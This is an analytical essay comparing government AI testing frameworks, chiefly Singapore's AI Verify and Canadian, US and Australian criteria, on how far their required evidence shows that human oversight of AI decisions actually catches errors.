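# Government testing frameworks for trustworthy AI and what they show about human oversight

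## What government testing frameworks are and what they set out to show

A government testing framework for AI is a published set of criteria for judging whether an AI system meets stated principles such as fairness, accountability or human oversight. It also sets out the evidence each criterion requires. An organisation that builds or uses an AI system works through the criteria, gathers the evidence and can then show the result to customers, regulators or the public. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a survey for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, found tools of this general kind on every inhabited continent.

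Suppose a company that screens job applications with AI tells a customer, a hospital, that its system is "under human oversight", and the hospital asks for proof. The company could send its written oversight policy, training certificates for the staff who review the AI's decisions, a log of the decisions they changed, or the results of a trial in which reviewers had to find planted errors. Each of these is evidence of something different. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) starts from the premise that a declaration of oversight does not prove oversight. It lists things to verify, including how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons, the time they spend and the training they have had. Reviewers also need the authority to decide freely and enough working hours to use it.

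### From principles to toolkits

The frameworks grew out of statements of principle, including two international ones from 2019. In April, an independent expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which lists seven requirements for AI systems, beginning with human agency and oversight and ending with accountability. In May, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to carry it out.

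In the current text, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and should put safeguards in place, including a capacity for human agency and oversight. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. An auditor could not check these provisions as written, because the text does not specify what a capacity for oversight consists of or how much of it is enough.

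Drafters began to write documents that organisations could fill in. The European expert group attached an assessment list to its guidelines and tested the list with volunteers from June to December 2019, through an open survey and in-depth interviews. It published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020 as a checklist that developers and users of AI complete themselves.

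Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released its first model framework in January 2019, before either the European or the OECD text. The second edition, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), came with a companion self-assessment guide. The PDPC turned existing principles into practices and said explicitly that it did not want to write new ones.

Later frameworks, such as Singapore's AI Verify, went further into testing, and governments have begun to cover newer kinds of AI system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over several steps. The IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It advises organisations to decide which steps need a person's approval, and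 then to audit regularly whether that oversight still works.

Publishers differ in how much they want a completed framework to prove. One of the PDPC's stated aims is to help an organisation demonstrate "reasonable efforts" to align its internal policies with accepted practice in data management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) sets a higher aim, that consumers should have a basis for trusting that products will work as intended. A company can meet the first aim and still fall short of the second, for example if it makes every reasonable effort but its hiring system turns away good nurses whom a hospital needs.

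### Testing, evaluation and assurance

Official documents use "testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" in overlapping ways. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework from the UK's Cross Government Testing Community, uses "testing" only for checks on the whole system, including its interfaces and data flows. "Evaluation" focuses on the AI model inside the system and includes interpreting test results. Assurance then gives people confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable.

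The UK government's guide traces the term "assurance" to accountancy and divides it into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Evaluating here means weighing risks and impacts, for instance against agreed benchmarks, which is a looser sense than Boban's. Communicating matters as much as measuring, because assurance is meant to give others evidence for judging whether a system deserves trust, and even a thorough test can't do that if the results stay in the vendor's files.

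Some of that evidence comes from process checks on the organisation and some from technical tests of the AI system. An organisation passes a process check by showing that it has a procedure or record in place. A technical test measures something about the system itself, such as its error rate. An emergency stop can be assessed either way. For a process check, the company documents that the stop mechanism exists. For a technical test, an engineer triggers it and times how long the system takes to shut down, a figure that Boban lists as "mean time to shutdown". A company could pass both and still not know whether the person on duty would press the button at the right moment.

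It also matters who does the checking. In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or uses the system assesses it. A UK government guide gives the imagined example of a waste-collection company that adapts a published questionnaire and fills it in before installing an AI sorting system. In third-party testing, an organisation that neither built nor deployed the system assesses it. In another imagined example from the guide, a company that sifts job candidates with AI gives an outside auditor access to its data and software. The company might not have thought to look at addresses itself, but the auditor finds that the model favours candidates from a certain area. Home addresses may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

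### Accountability, oversight and the loop

Accountability means that named people or bodies answer for how a system works and for its consequences. On a building site, for example, a named supervisor signs the crane's inspection sheet, so everyone knows whom to ask if the crane fails.

Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Like a lifeguard, the person assigned to watch needs both the training to recognise trouble and the means to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, consisting of monitoring and intervening, that organisations must assign to particular people. By its standard, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is demanding, because assigning someone to watch is not enough to meet it.

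Frameworks often describe oversight by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of decisions. The PDPC gives an everyday example for each of three positions:

- Human in the loop: nothing happens until a person approves it. A doctor may use AI to suggest diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition, but makes the final decision.
- Human over the loop: the system runs, and a person supervises and can step in. A driver follows a satellite navigation system's route and changes it on meeting congestion.
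- Human out of the loop: no person takes part in carrying out the decision. An online shop's software recommends products to customers by itself.

The PDPC advises organisations to choose a level of human oversight mainly by the probability and severity of harm, while allowing for what is feasible. Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. No human could review them all, and a poor allocation rarely hurts anyone, so Grab took people out of the loop for individual allocations and kept the model under review. Hiring at a hospital is slower, and the decisions matter much more to the people affected, which is a reason to keep a person in the loop.

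Yet specifying a person's loop position does not establish how well they do the job. One well-known risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in settings such as aviation has found that people both overlook problems the automated system fails to flag and act on wrong advice it gives. Studies of AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, have also found the bias, although its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result.

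The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), describes the opposite fault, in which decision-makers reject a system's suggestions on principle. It warns that human intervention can produce worse outcomes than the automated system would alone.

### Types of instrument

The word "framework" covers several kinds of document and tool, which leave an organisation with different things in hand at the end.

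| Type | What an organisation does | What it has at the end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Answers a list of questions about a system | A record of items met and unmet | ALTAI |
| Risk-management framework | Arranges how it finds, weighs and reduces risks | A continuing internal process | AI Risk Management Framework (United States) |
| Scored questionnaire | Answers questions that carry points | A score or risk level | Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) |
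| Software toolkit | Runs code on a model and its data | Measurements | AI Verify (Singapore) |
| Binding standard | Meets requirements that the law imposes | Compliance or a breach | AI Act (European Union) |

The types of framework overlap. A software toolkit can include a checklist, and a binding standard differs from the other types more in legal force than in form, since a legislature could make any of them compulsory.

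The tools also need checking. More than 38% of those Kaye and Dixon reviewed mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that the scholarly literature had shown to be problematic for assessing AI systems. They worry that a faulty tool creates false confidence. Scores need particular care because a single number looks easy to interpret but often isn't.

### From policy to reduced harm

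Showing that a system is under effective human oversight requires showing that a policy exists, that people follow it, that overseers catch errors, and that harm falls as a result. Each of these needs its own evidence, because proving one does not prove the next.

The sifting company's policy requires a trained reviewer to check every rejected application. The hospital can read the policy, but that won't show whether reviewers follow it. If the company also sets them a quota that leaves twenty seconds per application, the checks will be nominal even though the policy hasn't changed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) says the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how organisations design and implement it in practice. Gaube and colleagues say that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it creates an illusion of control.

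If logs show that reviewers open every file and change some of the decisions, the obvious statistic to calculate is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that human reviewers change or reject. The IMDA treats a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, while Boban warns that a high one may point to a poor model or to staff who distrust it. Both readings are sensible, but the rate doesn't measure whether the overrides were correct. If a system shortlists or rejects 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who overturns exactly those 50 leaves no errors. A reviewer who instead overturns 50 correct decisions doubles the errors to 100, with the same override rate of 5%.

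To tell the two apart, someone has to know which decisions were wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares simple checklists with empirical studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers see whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. A checklist item, such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, is easy to verify, but an assessor who stops there risks assuming that the oversight works. The studies give direct evidence, but running them takes much more work, and findings from one workplace may not apply to another.

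Catching errors reliably does not guarantee less harm. A reviewer may spot a wrongful rejection after the hospital has filled the post, or may lack the authority to reverse it. Reviewers may be excellent at finding misread dates but miss a pattern that disadvantages older applicants. Their performance can also decline over time. Boban notes that staff who rely on automation may lose the skills that make them useful as a backstop, so a trial from last year may overstate how well the team performs now.

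A company cannot infer from better outcomes alone that its human oversight worked. If wrongful rejections drop by half, the reviewers may be responsible, or the company may have installed a better model in the meantime. To attribute the improvement to oversight, the company would need a comparison, such as the same system over the same period with and without reviewers.

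## How Singapore's AI Verify turns oversight and accountability into checks

AI Verify is a voluntary framework from the Singapore government that companies use to assess AI systems against 11 principles, including accountability and human oversight. Its current text, from May 2025, has nine checks on human oversight. A company can use these checks to show that it has policies and tools for oversight, and can use one of them to show that people sometimes overrule the system. None of the nine measures whether overseers catch the system's errors.

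### From a pilot to the 2025 text

The IMDA and the PDPC launched AI Verify on 25 May 2022 as a pilot, with just enough features for early users to try. *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (Ministry of Communications and Information, 2022) listed ten companies that had already tested or commented on AI Verify, including Google, Singapore Airlines and two banks, DBS and Standard Chartered. The ministry said companies could use the pilot to back up their claims about a system, but that it did not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system would be safe or free from bias.

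According to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article from the time of the launch, all eight of the pilot's principles had process checks, but only explainability, robustness and fairness also had technical tests. A company therefore showed accountability and human oversight through documents alone, which is still the case in the 2025 text.

The IMDA released the framework and its software as open source on 7 June 2023. At that point the software could test what Singapore calls traditional AI, such as a model that sorts loan applicants into likely and unlikely payers, but not generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The revision of 29 May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI, according to *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a web page by the AI Verify Foundation, which oversees AI Verify's development.

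### Outcome, process, evidence

The *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025), by the IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, contains 112 checks. Each has three parts: an outcome the company wants, a process for achieving it, and evidence that the company followed the process. For check 9.4.1, the outcome is a policy for retiring AI systems safely. The process includes writing a manual on how to deactivate a model, and the evidence is the manual, with the criteria for using it. The company then ticks Yes, No or N/A and can elaborate in a text box.

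Only five of the 112 checks are labelled "technical testing", and none of those five concerns oversight or accountability. The evidence description for nearly all the others begins with "documentary evidence".

The document sets no minimum number of Yes answers and no pass mark for any oversight check. This was deliberate, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that there is "no pass or fail". Even in the technical tests for generative AI, the company's own staff, such as the product manager and the risk team, decide whether the scores are acceptable.

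The designers of AI Verify originally left room for pass marks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, a think tank's guide to the pilot, lists "thresholds" as a fifth component, after definitions, criteria, processes and metrics. These would be recognised values from regulators or industry bodies. The pilot left them blank because AI and the methods for testing it were changing too quickly, but the IMDA intended to add them later. *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* (2022), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, says one aim of the pilot was to start collecting industry consensus on acceptable performance. Three years later, the framework had four elements (principles, outcomes, processes and evidence), and thresholds were not among them.

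A "Yes" therefore means roughly that the organization has the document. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the pilot software's report on process checks listed which documents were present and which were missing. A reader could see that a procedure manual existed, but would have to ask for the manual to judge its quality.

### The nine oversight checks

The table's last column shows how far each check's evidence reaches along the path from a written policy to reduced harm.

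| Check | What the company does | Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1.1 Independent reviewers | Keeps reviewers separate from those who train and deploy models | A strategy for independent oversight | A policy exists |
| 10.2.1 Documentation flow | Sets up a guided way to record key information and decision criteria | The guided flow | A procedure exists |
| 10.2.2 Information by role | Organises information for different users, such as model reviewers | The data management system | A tool exists |
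| 10.3.1 Human role | Defines whether people are in, over or out of the loop | The definition, possibly with escalation routes | A policy exists |
| 10.3.2 Uncertain cases and overrides | Considers having the system flag cases it is unsure of; monitors and evaluates overrides | The design consideration, and instances of overrides | People sometimes act |
| 10.3.3 Outlier detection | Builds in a way to detect inputs unlike the training data | The mechanism | A tool exists |
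| 10.4.1 Pre-release review | Presents performance, explainability and fairness results to several teams | The review process | A procedure exists; minutes would show its use |
| 10.5.1 Re-testing | Reviews live models continuously or at intervals | A frequency and process for re-testing | A schedule exists; test records would show its use |
| 10.6.1 Declaration | States where AI complements or replaces people | The declaration | A policy exists |

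Much of this is oversight of the model by specialists, and has little to do with the people who review its daily decisions. In 10.1.1, colleagues check a model that someone else built. In 10.4.1, data scientists, lawyers and ethics staff look at results before release. These reviews are useful because an independent team can stop a bad model before it reaches anyone. But a customer can't tell from a strategy for independent model review whether a competent person checks each decision.

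The evidence required is also often weaker than the outcome it is meant to support. Outcome 10.2 is that the people involved are "adequately trained and equipped" for proper oversight, yet its two checks concern how the company stores and presents information, and neither requires training records. The framework could have required them, since the evidence for security training in check 5.1.1 can include attendance records, assessments and certifications. Similarly, the introduction to the oversight principle says that people should be able to override the system when it produces a bad outcome, but none of the nine checks requires the company to demonstrate that they can.

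Check 10.3.1, on the human role, accepts a human in, over or out of the loop. A company can answer Yes by documenting that its system runs with no person in the loop, which may be sensible for film recommendations. Someone who sees only the Yes therefore can't tell whether anyone oversees the system. The most useful part of this check may be its note on escalation. High-risk systems can go to management or an AI governance committee for approval before launch, and the company also needs a route for disputes about the system's outputs. The IMDA suggests logging past disputes and how they ended. Such a log would show that people use the policy, but the IMDA says only that it "can help".

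Check 10.3.2 comes closest to evidence about what overseers do. Under the first of its two parts, a company should "consider" designing the system to flag decisions it is significantly unsure of, so that a person can review them. The company only needs evidence that it considered this, so it could decide against flagging and still tick Yes. Flagging also helps only when the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes, because a reviewer who sees only the flagged cases will miss the errors the model makes confidently.

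For the second part, the company monitors and evaluates the instances in which "human operators or other systems" override the AI's decisions. This is the only part of the nine checks where the evidence must include things that overseers have done. Overrides by other software count too, so a long list doesn't necessarily mean that people intervened often, and the list doesn't establish which overrides were correct. The sentence also refers only to generative AI, although the check as a whole covers both generative and traditional AI. A company with a traditional scoring model could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to report overrides here.

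Check 10.3.3 covers the detection of outliers, or unusual inputs. Suppose a bank trained its model on salaried employees and then receives an application from a musician with irregular income. An outlier score can warn the reviewer that the model's training data included few such cases. The company has to show that it has the mechanism, but not that anyone reads the warnings or treats those applications differently. A safety check, 4.5.1, covers much the same mechanism, so a company can earn a Yes under two principles by building it once.

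The re-testing in 10.5.1 can happen on a schedule, such as every two years, or after an event such as new data or a substantial modification. It applies to the model, so a company could re-test its software every month and never test its human reviewers, whose attention and skill can also decline.

The declaration in 10.6.1 is presented as only a statement, but it can still be useful to people outside the company. For example, an applicant who learns that software made the decision without human involvement at least knows what to challenge.

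### The log that records acceptance and rejection

One of the most useful records for judging oversight appears in a separate part of the document, under reproducibility. Check 3.4.1 requires the company to log all the model's inputs and outputs and keep them for a reasonable time. The log would include whether "a human accepted or rejected" the AI's recommendation, especially where the system requires a human in the loop.

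With such a log, an assessor can see whether reviewers ever disagree with the system, and can compare one reviewer with another or this month with last. The check does not mention reviewers' reasons or the time they spend on each case. It also lets the company decide what counts as a "reasonable duration" for storing the log. A bank, for example, may not learn for years that a loan recommendation was wrong, and by then it may have deleted the log.

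Other parts of the document also cover oversight. For security check 5.11.1, a company can show that it has adequate human oversight of the model's outputs, "when viable or appropriate", to detect intrusions or data drift. Safety check 4.4.1 calls for a review after deployment by someone who knows how people use the model in practice. The evidence for robustness check 6.7.1 can include an alert that pauses the system when it crosses a threshold set by the company. The company should then flag decisions made during the affected period for re-evaluation, and possibly for redress. This is one of the few passages that connect a fault in the system to the people it may have harmed.

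### Accountability

AI Verify treats accountability mainly as internal management, through clear mechanisms for overseeing how the organisation develops and deploys AI. The May 2025 PDF has 16 accountability checks, but the AI Verify Foundation's web page puts the number at 14. A company that reports "all accountability checks complete" should therefore name the version it used.

Four of the checks concern policy. The company writes an AI policy that separates acceptable, unacceptable and illegal uses (9.1.1). This check also covers mechanisms for recourse, and its evidence includes reports and statistics on violations. The company documents the setting in which it will use the system (9.2.1), prepares for retiring it (9.4.1) and assesses whether a method without AI would do the job (9.11.1).

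Five more checks cover roles and resources. A company can adapt an existing structure such as the "three lines of defence", in which operating staff manage risks, a separate risk function supervises them and internal audit checks both (9.5.1). It sets up an AI governance committee drawn from several departments (9.5.2), trains staff in their duties (9.5.3), limits who can change or launch models (9.6.1) and keeps an inventory of its AI systems (9.12.1). The evidence for training is a list of courses and attendees.

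The incident check, 9.5.4, is among the most demanding in AI Verify. The company verifies that its response team has the right skills, and measures how often the company carries out recommendations that follow from incidents and security checks. That rate would be evidence of accountability in practice, since a company that investigated every failure but changed nothing would score badly. But the evidence box calls only for documents outlining roles, responsibilities and key processes, so a company could tick Yes without disclosing the rate.

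Check 9.10.1 covers feedback from outsiders before and after deployment, and gives "human proficiency tests" as one example of a suitable exercise. This is the closest the accountability section comes to testing people, but the required evidence is only that the company gathered feedback and used it.

Four checks cover suppliers. To meet them, the company selects suppliers that fit its approach and takes action when they fall short (9.3.1), and it sets out responsibilities in contracts (9.7.1). If it uses someone else's "black box" model, it explains why it needs the model (9.9.1) and tries to learn how the supplier built it and where it performs poorly (9.9.2). This matters for oversight because a reviewer who doesn't know a model's weak spots has little idea where to look. The last check calls for evidence of "effort undertaken", so a company can meet it even if the supplier refuses to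 answer.

The remaining check, 9.8.1, is for an audit trail that links each prediction to the model version that produced it. If an applicant complains in June about a decision from January, the bank can use the trail to find out which version made the recommendation.

On the whole, the accountability evidence shows more of what people actually do than the oversight evidence does, because it includes records such as violation statistics, attendance lists and letters to suppliers. But none of the 16 checks requires the company to name the individual who answers for a particular system. A company can satisfy them by making a committee responsible, which can easily leave no individual accountable.

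### What the 2025 revision changed

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* reproduces the earlier wording of items from the 2023 version. The oversight principle had five outcomes then and now has six, because the drafters moved "independent oversight" there from accountability, where it had been item 9.4. The other five outcomes kept their wording, but their numbers went up by one. This affects comparisons between reports from before and after May 2025, because "10.1" used to mean training and information and now means independent reviewers.

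The line in 10.3.2 about monitoring overrides is almost certainly new, because it concerns generative AI, which the software could not test in 2023. It is also the only addition that brings evidence of human behaviour into the oversight checks.

Accountability grew much more, from five outcomes to twelve. Eight are new, including those on AI policy, retiring systems, responsibilities along the supply chain and the inventory. The revision also expands the old check on reporting and responding to decisions into the present incident process. It loosens the committee requirement slightly by letting a company fold responsibility for AI into its existing risk or compliance structures where a committee across departments isn't practical. This is a fair concession to small firms, but it makes a Yes answer harder to interpret.

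Singapore has also published crosswalks, tables that match the items of one framework to those of another. The IMDA and NIST, the US standards agency, matched AI Verify to NIST's general framework for managing AI risks (NIST, 2023). AI Verify's oversight items matched at least 12 of that framework's 19 categories. A newer table (NIST, 2025) covers more than 200 recommended actions for generative AI, and only one of them corresponds to an oversight check, 10.3.2. The two tables aren't directly comparable, because the generative AI guidance is much more detailed than the general framework. But a company that has worked through that guidance and hopes to reuse its evidence in Singapore should expect to prepare most of the oversight section from scratch.

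### A bank that can answer Yes nine times

Suppose a bank uses a traditional AI model to screen loan applications. The model recommends approval or rejection, and a credit officer has to confirm each recommendation. The officers are busy and confirm every one within seconds.

The bank fills in the oversight section honestly. A risk team that neither trains nor deploys models reviews the software, under a written strategy (10.1.1). Staff document each model on a standard form (10.2.1), and a database gives risk staff and credit officers the information each group needs (10.2.2). Under the procedure manual, the officer is in the loop and disputes go to a committee (10.3.1). The designers considered how to handle uncertain cases, so scores near the cut-off are flagged, and the bank keeps a register of overrides, which is empty (10.3.2). Unusual applications trigger a warning (10.3.3). Several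 departments reviewed the model before launch (10.4.1), and the bank re-tests it every year (10.5.1) and tells customers in a notice that AI recommends and a person decides (10.6.1).

The bank now has nine Yes answers, each supported by a real document. An auditor might question the empty register, but the bank could reply that the sentence on overrides applies to generative AI, and that its officers had nothing to report anyway.

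Suppose the model handles 2,000 applications a month and gets 60 wrong, and this bank corrects none of the errors. A second bank has the same model, error rate and paperwork, but its officers read the files and correct 45 of the 60 errors without overturning any good decisions. Both banks have the same answers in the oversight section, even though the first lets through 60 errors a month and the second 15.

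The log from check 3.4.1 would show the difference between the two banks, since the first rejected no recommendations and the second rejected 45. An assessor would have to open the log to see this, and would still need to know which recommendations were wrong. AI Verify has no rule on how to interpret the log.

### The case for starting with documents

The nine checks are still useful, because measuring effectiveness depends on what they require. Suppose researchers want to find out how many of the model's errors the first bank's officers catch. They need the role definition, which states who reviews applications and what those people may change. They need the log of recommendations and responses, and the audit trail that links each recommendation to a model version. They also need people independent enough to report an embarrassing result, and an escalation route that brings the result to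 somebody who can act on it. At a bank with none of this, researchers could not measure effectiveness, and officers might confirm every recommendation for years without any record of it.

Documents also take much less work to produce and check than the empirical tests of oversight that Langer and colleagues describe. AI Verify is voluntary, and a small company that had to run an experiment on its reviewers before completing the form might well not start. Written answers also commit the company to specific claims. If it ticks Yes for logging and has no log, an auditor can show that the answer is false, which is almost impossible to do with a general statement like "we take oversight seriously".

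There is also a decent argument against a universal pass mark, because the share of errors that reviewers should catch depends on how much harm an error does. A figure suitable for loans would make no sense for film recommendations. *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* reports that the Singapore government originally planned to let businesses set their own benchmarks, then develop acceptable levels for each industry as more of them used the framework. That was a reasonable way to start in 2022, but it is harder to justify in the 2025 text, which still has no benchmark for oversight in any industry.

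The defence of the checks is that they prepare for measurement, but the framework doesn't include the measurement itself. It does already cover most of the data needed. Besides the log, robustness check 6.7.1 includes comparing the model's accuracy with "ground truth", meaning what actually happened, such as whether a customer repaid an approved loan. Rejected applicants have no loan to repay, so the bank would need another method for them, such as having experts re-examine a sample of files. Under safety check 4.3.1, a company evaluates whether its safeguards are "working as intended". A company that counts its credit officers as a safeguard could test them under this check, although the evidence list doesn't include such a test.

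A tenth oversight check could close the gap without setting a pass mark. A company would take a sample of cases with known correct answers and report how many of the system's errors its reviewers corrected and how many correct decisions they changed to wrong ones. In the example, the first bank would have to report that its reviewers corrected 0 of 60 errors.

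## How other governments write oversight into their criteria

Other governments also rely mostly on documents to show human oversight, but some require things that AI Verify leaves out. Canada requires a human decision for higher-risk government systems. Australia requires its agencies to test whether people can control a system, and the UK's data protection regulator expects reviewers to have the authority and time to disagree with a system. None of these oversight criteria requires an organisation to report how many of a system's errors its reviewers catch.

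### The United States: policies and open questions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It groups its outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and two of its numbered items deal directly with human oversight.

GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies and procedures that distinguish the people who work with an AI system from those who oversee it, and define each group's responsibilities. For example, a hospital using a diagnostic model would specify which doctors use its suggestions and who monitors it. MAP 3.5 calls on the organisation to define, assess and document its human oversight processes for a particular system. "Assess" could mean testing the reviewers, or only having a manager read through the procedure once a year.

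NIST publishes a playbook of suggestions for meeting each item, which it describes as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". Organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards, so the wording may change.

The playbook lists eight suggested actions for GOVERN 3.2, all beginning with the word "Establish". They include establishing policies on who uses, monitors and oversees a system, training protocols for operators and overseers, and procedures for tracking risks and outcomes when people and AI work together. One suggestion is to establish "policies for the development of proficiency standards" for people who operate or oversee AI. This covers only writing the policy, and the organisation would still have to use it to develop a standard and then check whether its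 staff meet it.

The playbook also lists questions that an organisation can answer in its documentation, which are more searching than the actions. One is how the organisation assesses whether staff have the "necessary skills, training, resources, and domain knowledge" for their responsibilities. Another is how the accountable people will respond if an attack or a shift in conditions changes the system's accuracy.

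To answer a "how" question, a company has to describe what it does rather than tick a box. Suppose two banks answer the question about skills. The first writes that its credit officers take an online course every January. The second writes that it slips 40 applications with known errors into the officers' work each quarter and retrains anyone who misses more than five. The second bank clearly knows more about its officers' skills. But NIST sets no standard for a good answer, and both banks have documented what the playbook suggests.

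NIST's playbook is more specific about accountability than AI Verify, which lets a company make a committee responsible without naming anyone. The playbook's questions include who is "ultimately responsible for the decisions of the AI" and whether this person knows the system's intended uses and limitations. They also include who will receive concerns about the system and whether they have the authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. A company that answers these questions honestly has to identify someone, and may find that the person it had in mind can't switch the system off.

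NIST's drafters evidently knew of the doubts about oversight policies. Their reading list for GOVERN 3.2 includes Ben Green's article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

### Canada: a score that decides whether a person must decide

Canada's federal departments must complete the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire, before they start using an automated decision system. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions include whether a decision is reversible and whether the system uses personal information. The mitigation questions cover how the department manages the risks, such as by consulting people, checking data quality, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy.

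The calculation has three steps:

1. The department adds up its risk points to get a raw impact score.
2. If it has at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. If it has fewer, the raw score stands.
3. It converts the result to a percentage of the maximum score, which gives the impact level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

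Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department's duties depend on the system's level. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions "without direct human involvement". At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision.

A single mitigation point can determine whether an official has to decide each application. Suppose a department builds a system that assesses applications for a housing benefit, and the system's raw score is 93 out of 169, or 55%. This puts it at Level III, where an official has to make every final decision. To earn a 15% deduction, the department needs 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which is 61.6. With 61 points the system stays at Level III, but with 62 its score falls to 0.85 × 93 = 79.05, or about 46.8%, which puts it at Level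 II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

The deduction doesn't have this effect on every system:

| Raw score | Raw percentage and level | After the 15% deduction | Must a human still decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 55.0%, Level III | 46.8%, Level II | No |
| 99 | 58.6%, Level III | 49.8%, Level II | No |
| 102 | 60.4%, Level III | 51.3%, Level III | Yes |
| 130 | 76.9%, Level IV | 65.4%, Level III | Yes |

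The cut-off is a raw percentage of about 58.8%, because 85% of that is 50%. Systems in roughly the bottom third of the Level III range can therefore move down to Level II and lose the duty. Under the 2023 text, a system that moves down also no longer needs its staff to complete training courses or the deputy head, the department's most senior official, to approve it.

There is a reasonable case for the deduction because it rewards departments for careful work, some of which helps to correct bad decisions. An easy appeal process and an audit trail, for example, may help an applicant get a wrongful refusal reversed. But the deduction depends only on the total score, so a department can earn it with measures that do nothing for an applicant whom the system gets wrong. Removing names from the data protects a family's privacy but doesn't help them get a benefit they were wrongly refused. A department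 could even score zero on consultation, which carries 10 points, and still pass the threshold with the other 67.

Another weakness is the instruction to "select the lowest score option" when a department doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it counts an unknown risk as a low one. A department that knows little about how its system affects disabled applicants could score lower than one that has studied the problem and found it serious.

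Some safeguards reduce the risk of a wrong level. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and must publish the final results. Carrying out the measures a level requires doesn't lower the system's level later, since only a new assessment can change it. Publication also lets outsiders check the arithmetic. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one claims-processing system, which used an older version of the questionnaire, list a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. The system therefore got no deduction, and was at Level I even without one.

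The duty in the 2023 text covers who makes the final decision but not how well they make it. An official who confirms every recommendation within seconds has still made the final decision. In November 2024, the Government of Canada tried to tighten this in a draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override its decisions. Under this wording, the housing system's drop to Level II would mean that officials could step in but wouldn't have to look at each case.

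The draft also required departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. This requirement is broader than AI Verify's line on overrides, which refers only to generative AI. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft shows what the reformers wanted, but the adopted text differs from it, at least in numbering. According to the current guidance for the questionnaire, human involvement still increases with the impact level.

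Two other features make the Canadian rules hard to avoid. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, so a department can't escape it by putting an official at the end of the process. The directive also makes a specific official responsible for meeting its requirements, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, and that official's name goes into the questionnaire.

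### Australia: a compulsory test with no method

Unlike the American and Canadian texts, Australia's technical standard for government agencies requires a test of human control. Under Criterion 97, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*, agencies must "perform controllability testing to verify human oversight and control, and system control requirements".

The agency that wrote it doesn't explain what the test consists of. Suppose the tax office has a system that flags suspicious returns, and an officer decides whether to investigate them. An engineer could press the pause button and confirm that the system stops. The engineer could also change one of its flags by hand and check that the system doesn't change it back. Or the tax office could mix 40 wrongly flagged returns into a batch of 400 and count how many the officers release.

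All of these could pass as controllability testing, but only the last shows whether the officers exercise control well. The first two take much less work, so a busy team will probably choose them. The phrase "system control requirements" makes this more likely, because testers will check the system against requirements that the agency has presumably set for itself. If those requirements include a pause button but no target for catching errors, the test will cover the button but not whether officers catch errors.

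Criterion 97 also has no metric or pass mark, and doesn't specify who should take part. The lack of a pass mark is defensible, for the same reason as in AI Verify. The lack of a method is harder to explain, because the criteria around it are more detailed. For performance, agencies must test against metrics they define in advance (criterion 96). For calibration, they measure performance under various operating conditions and check that the system rejects settings outside the permitted range (criterion 99).

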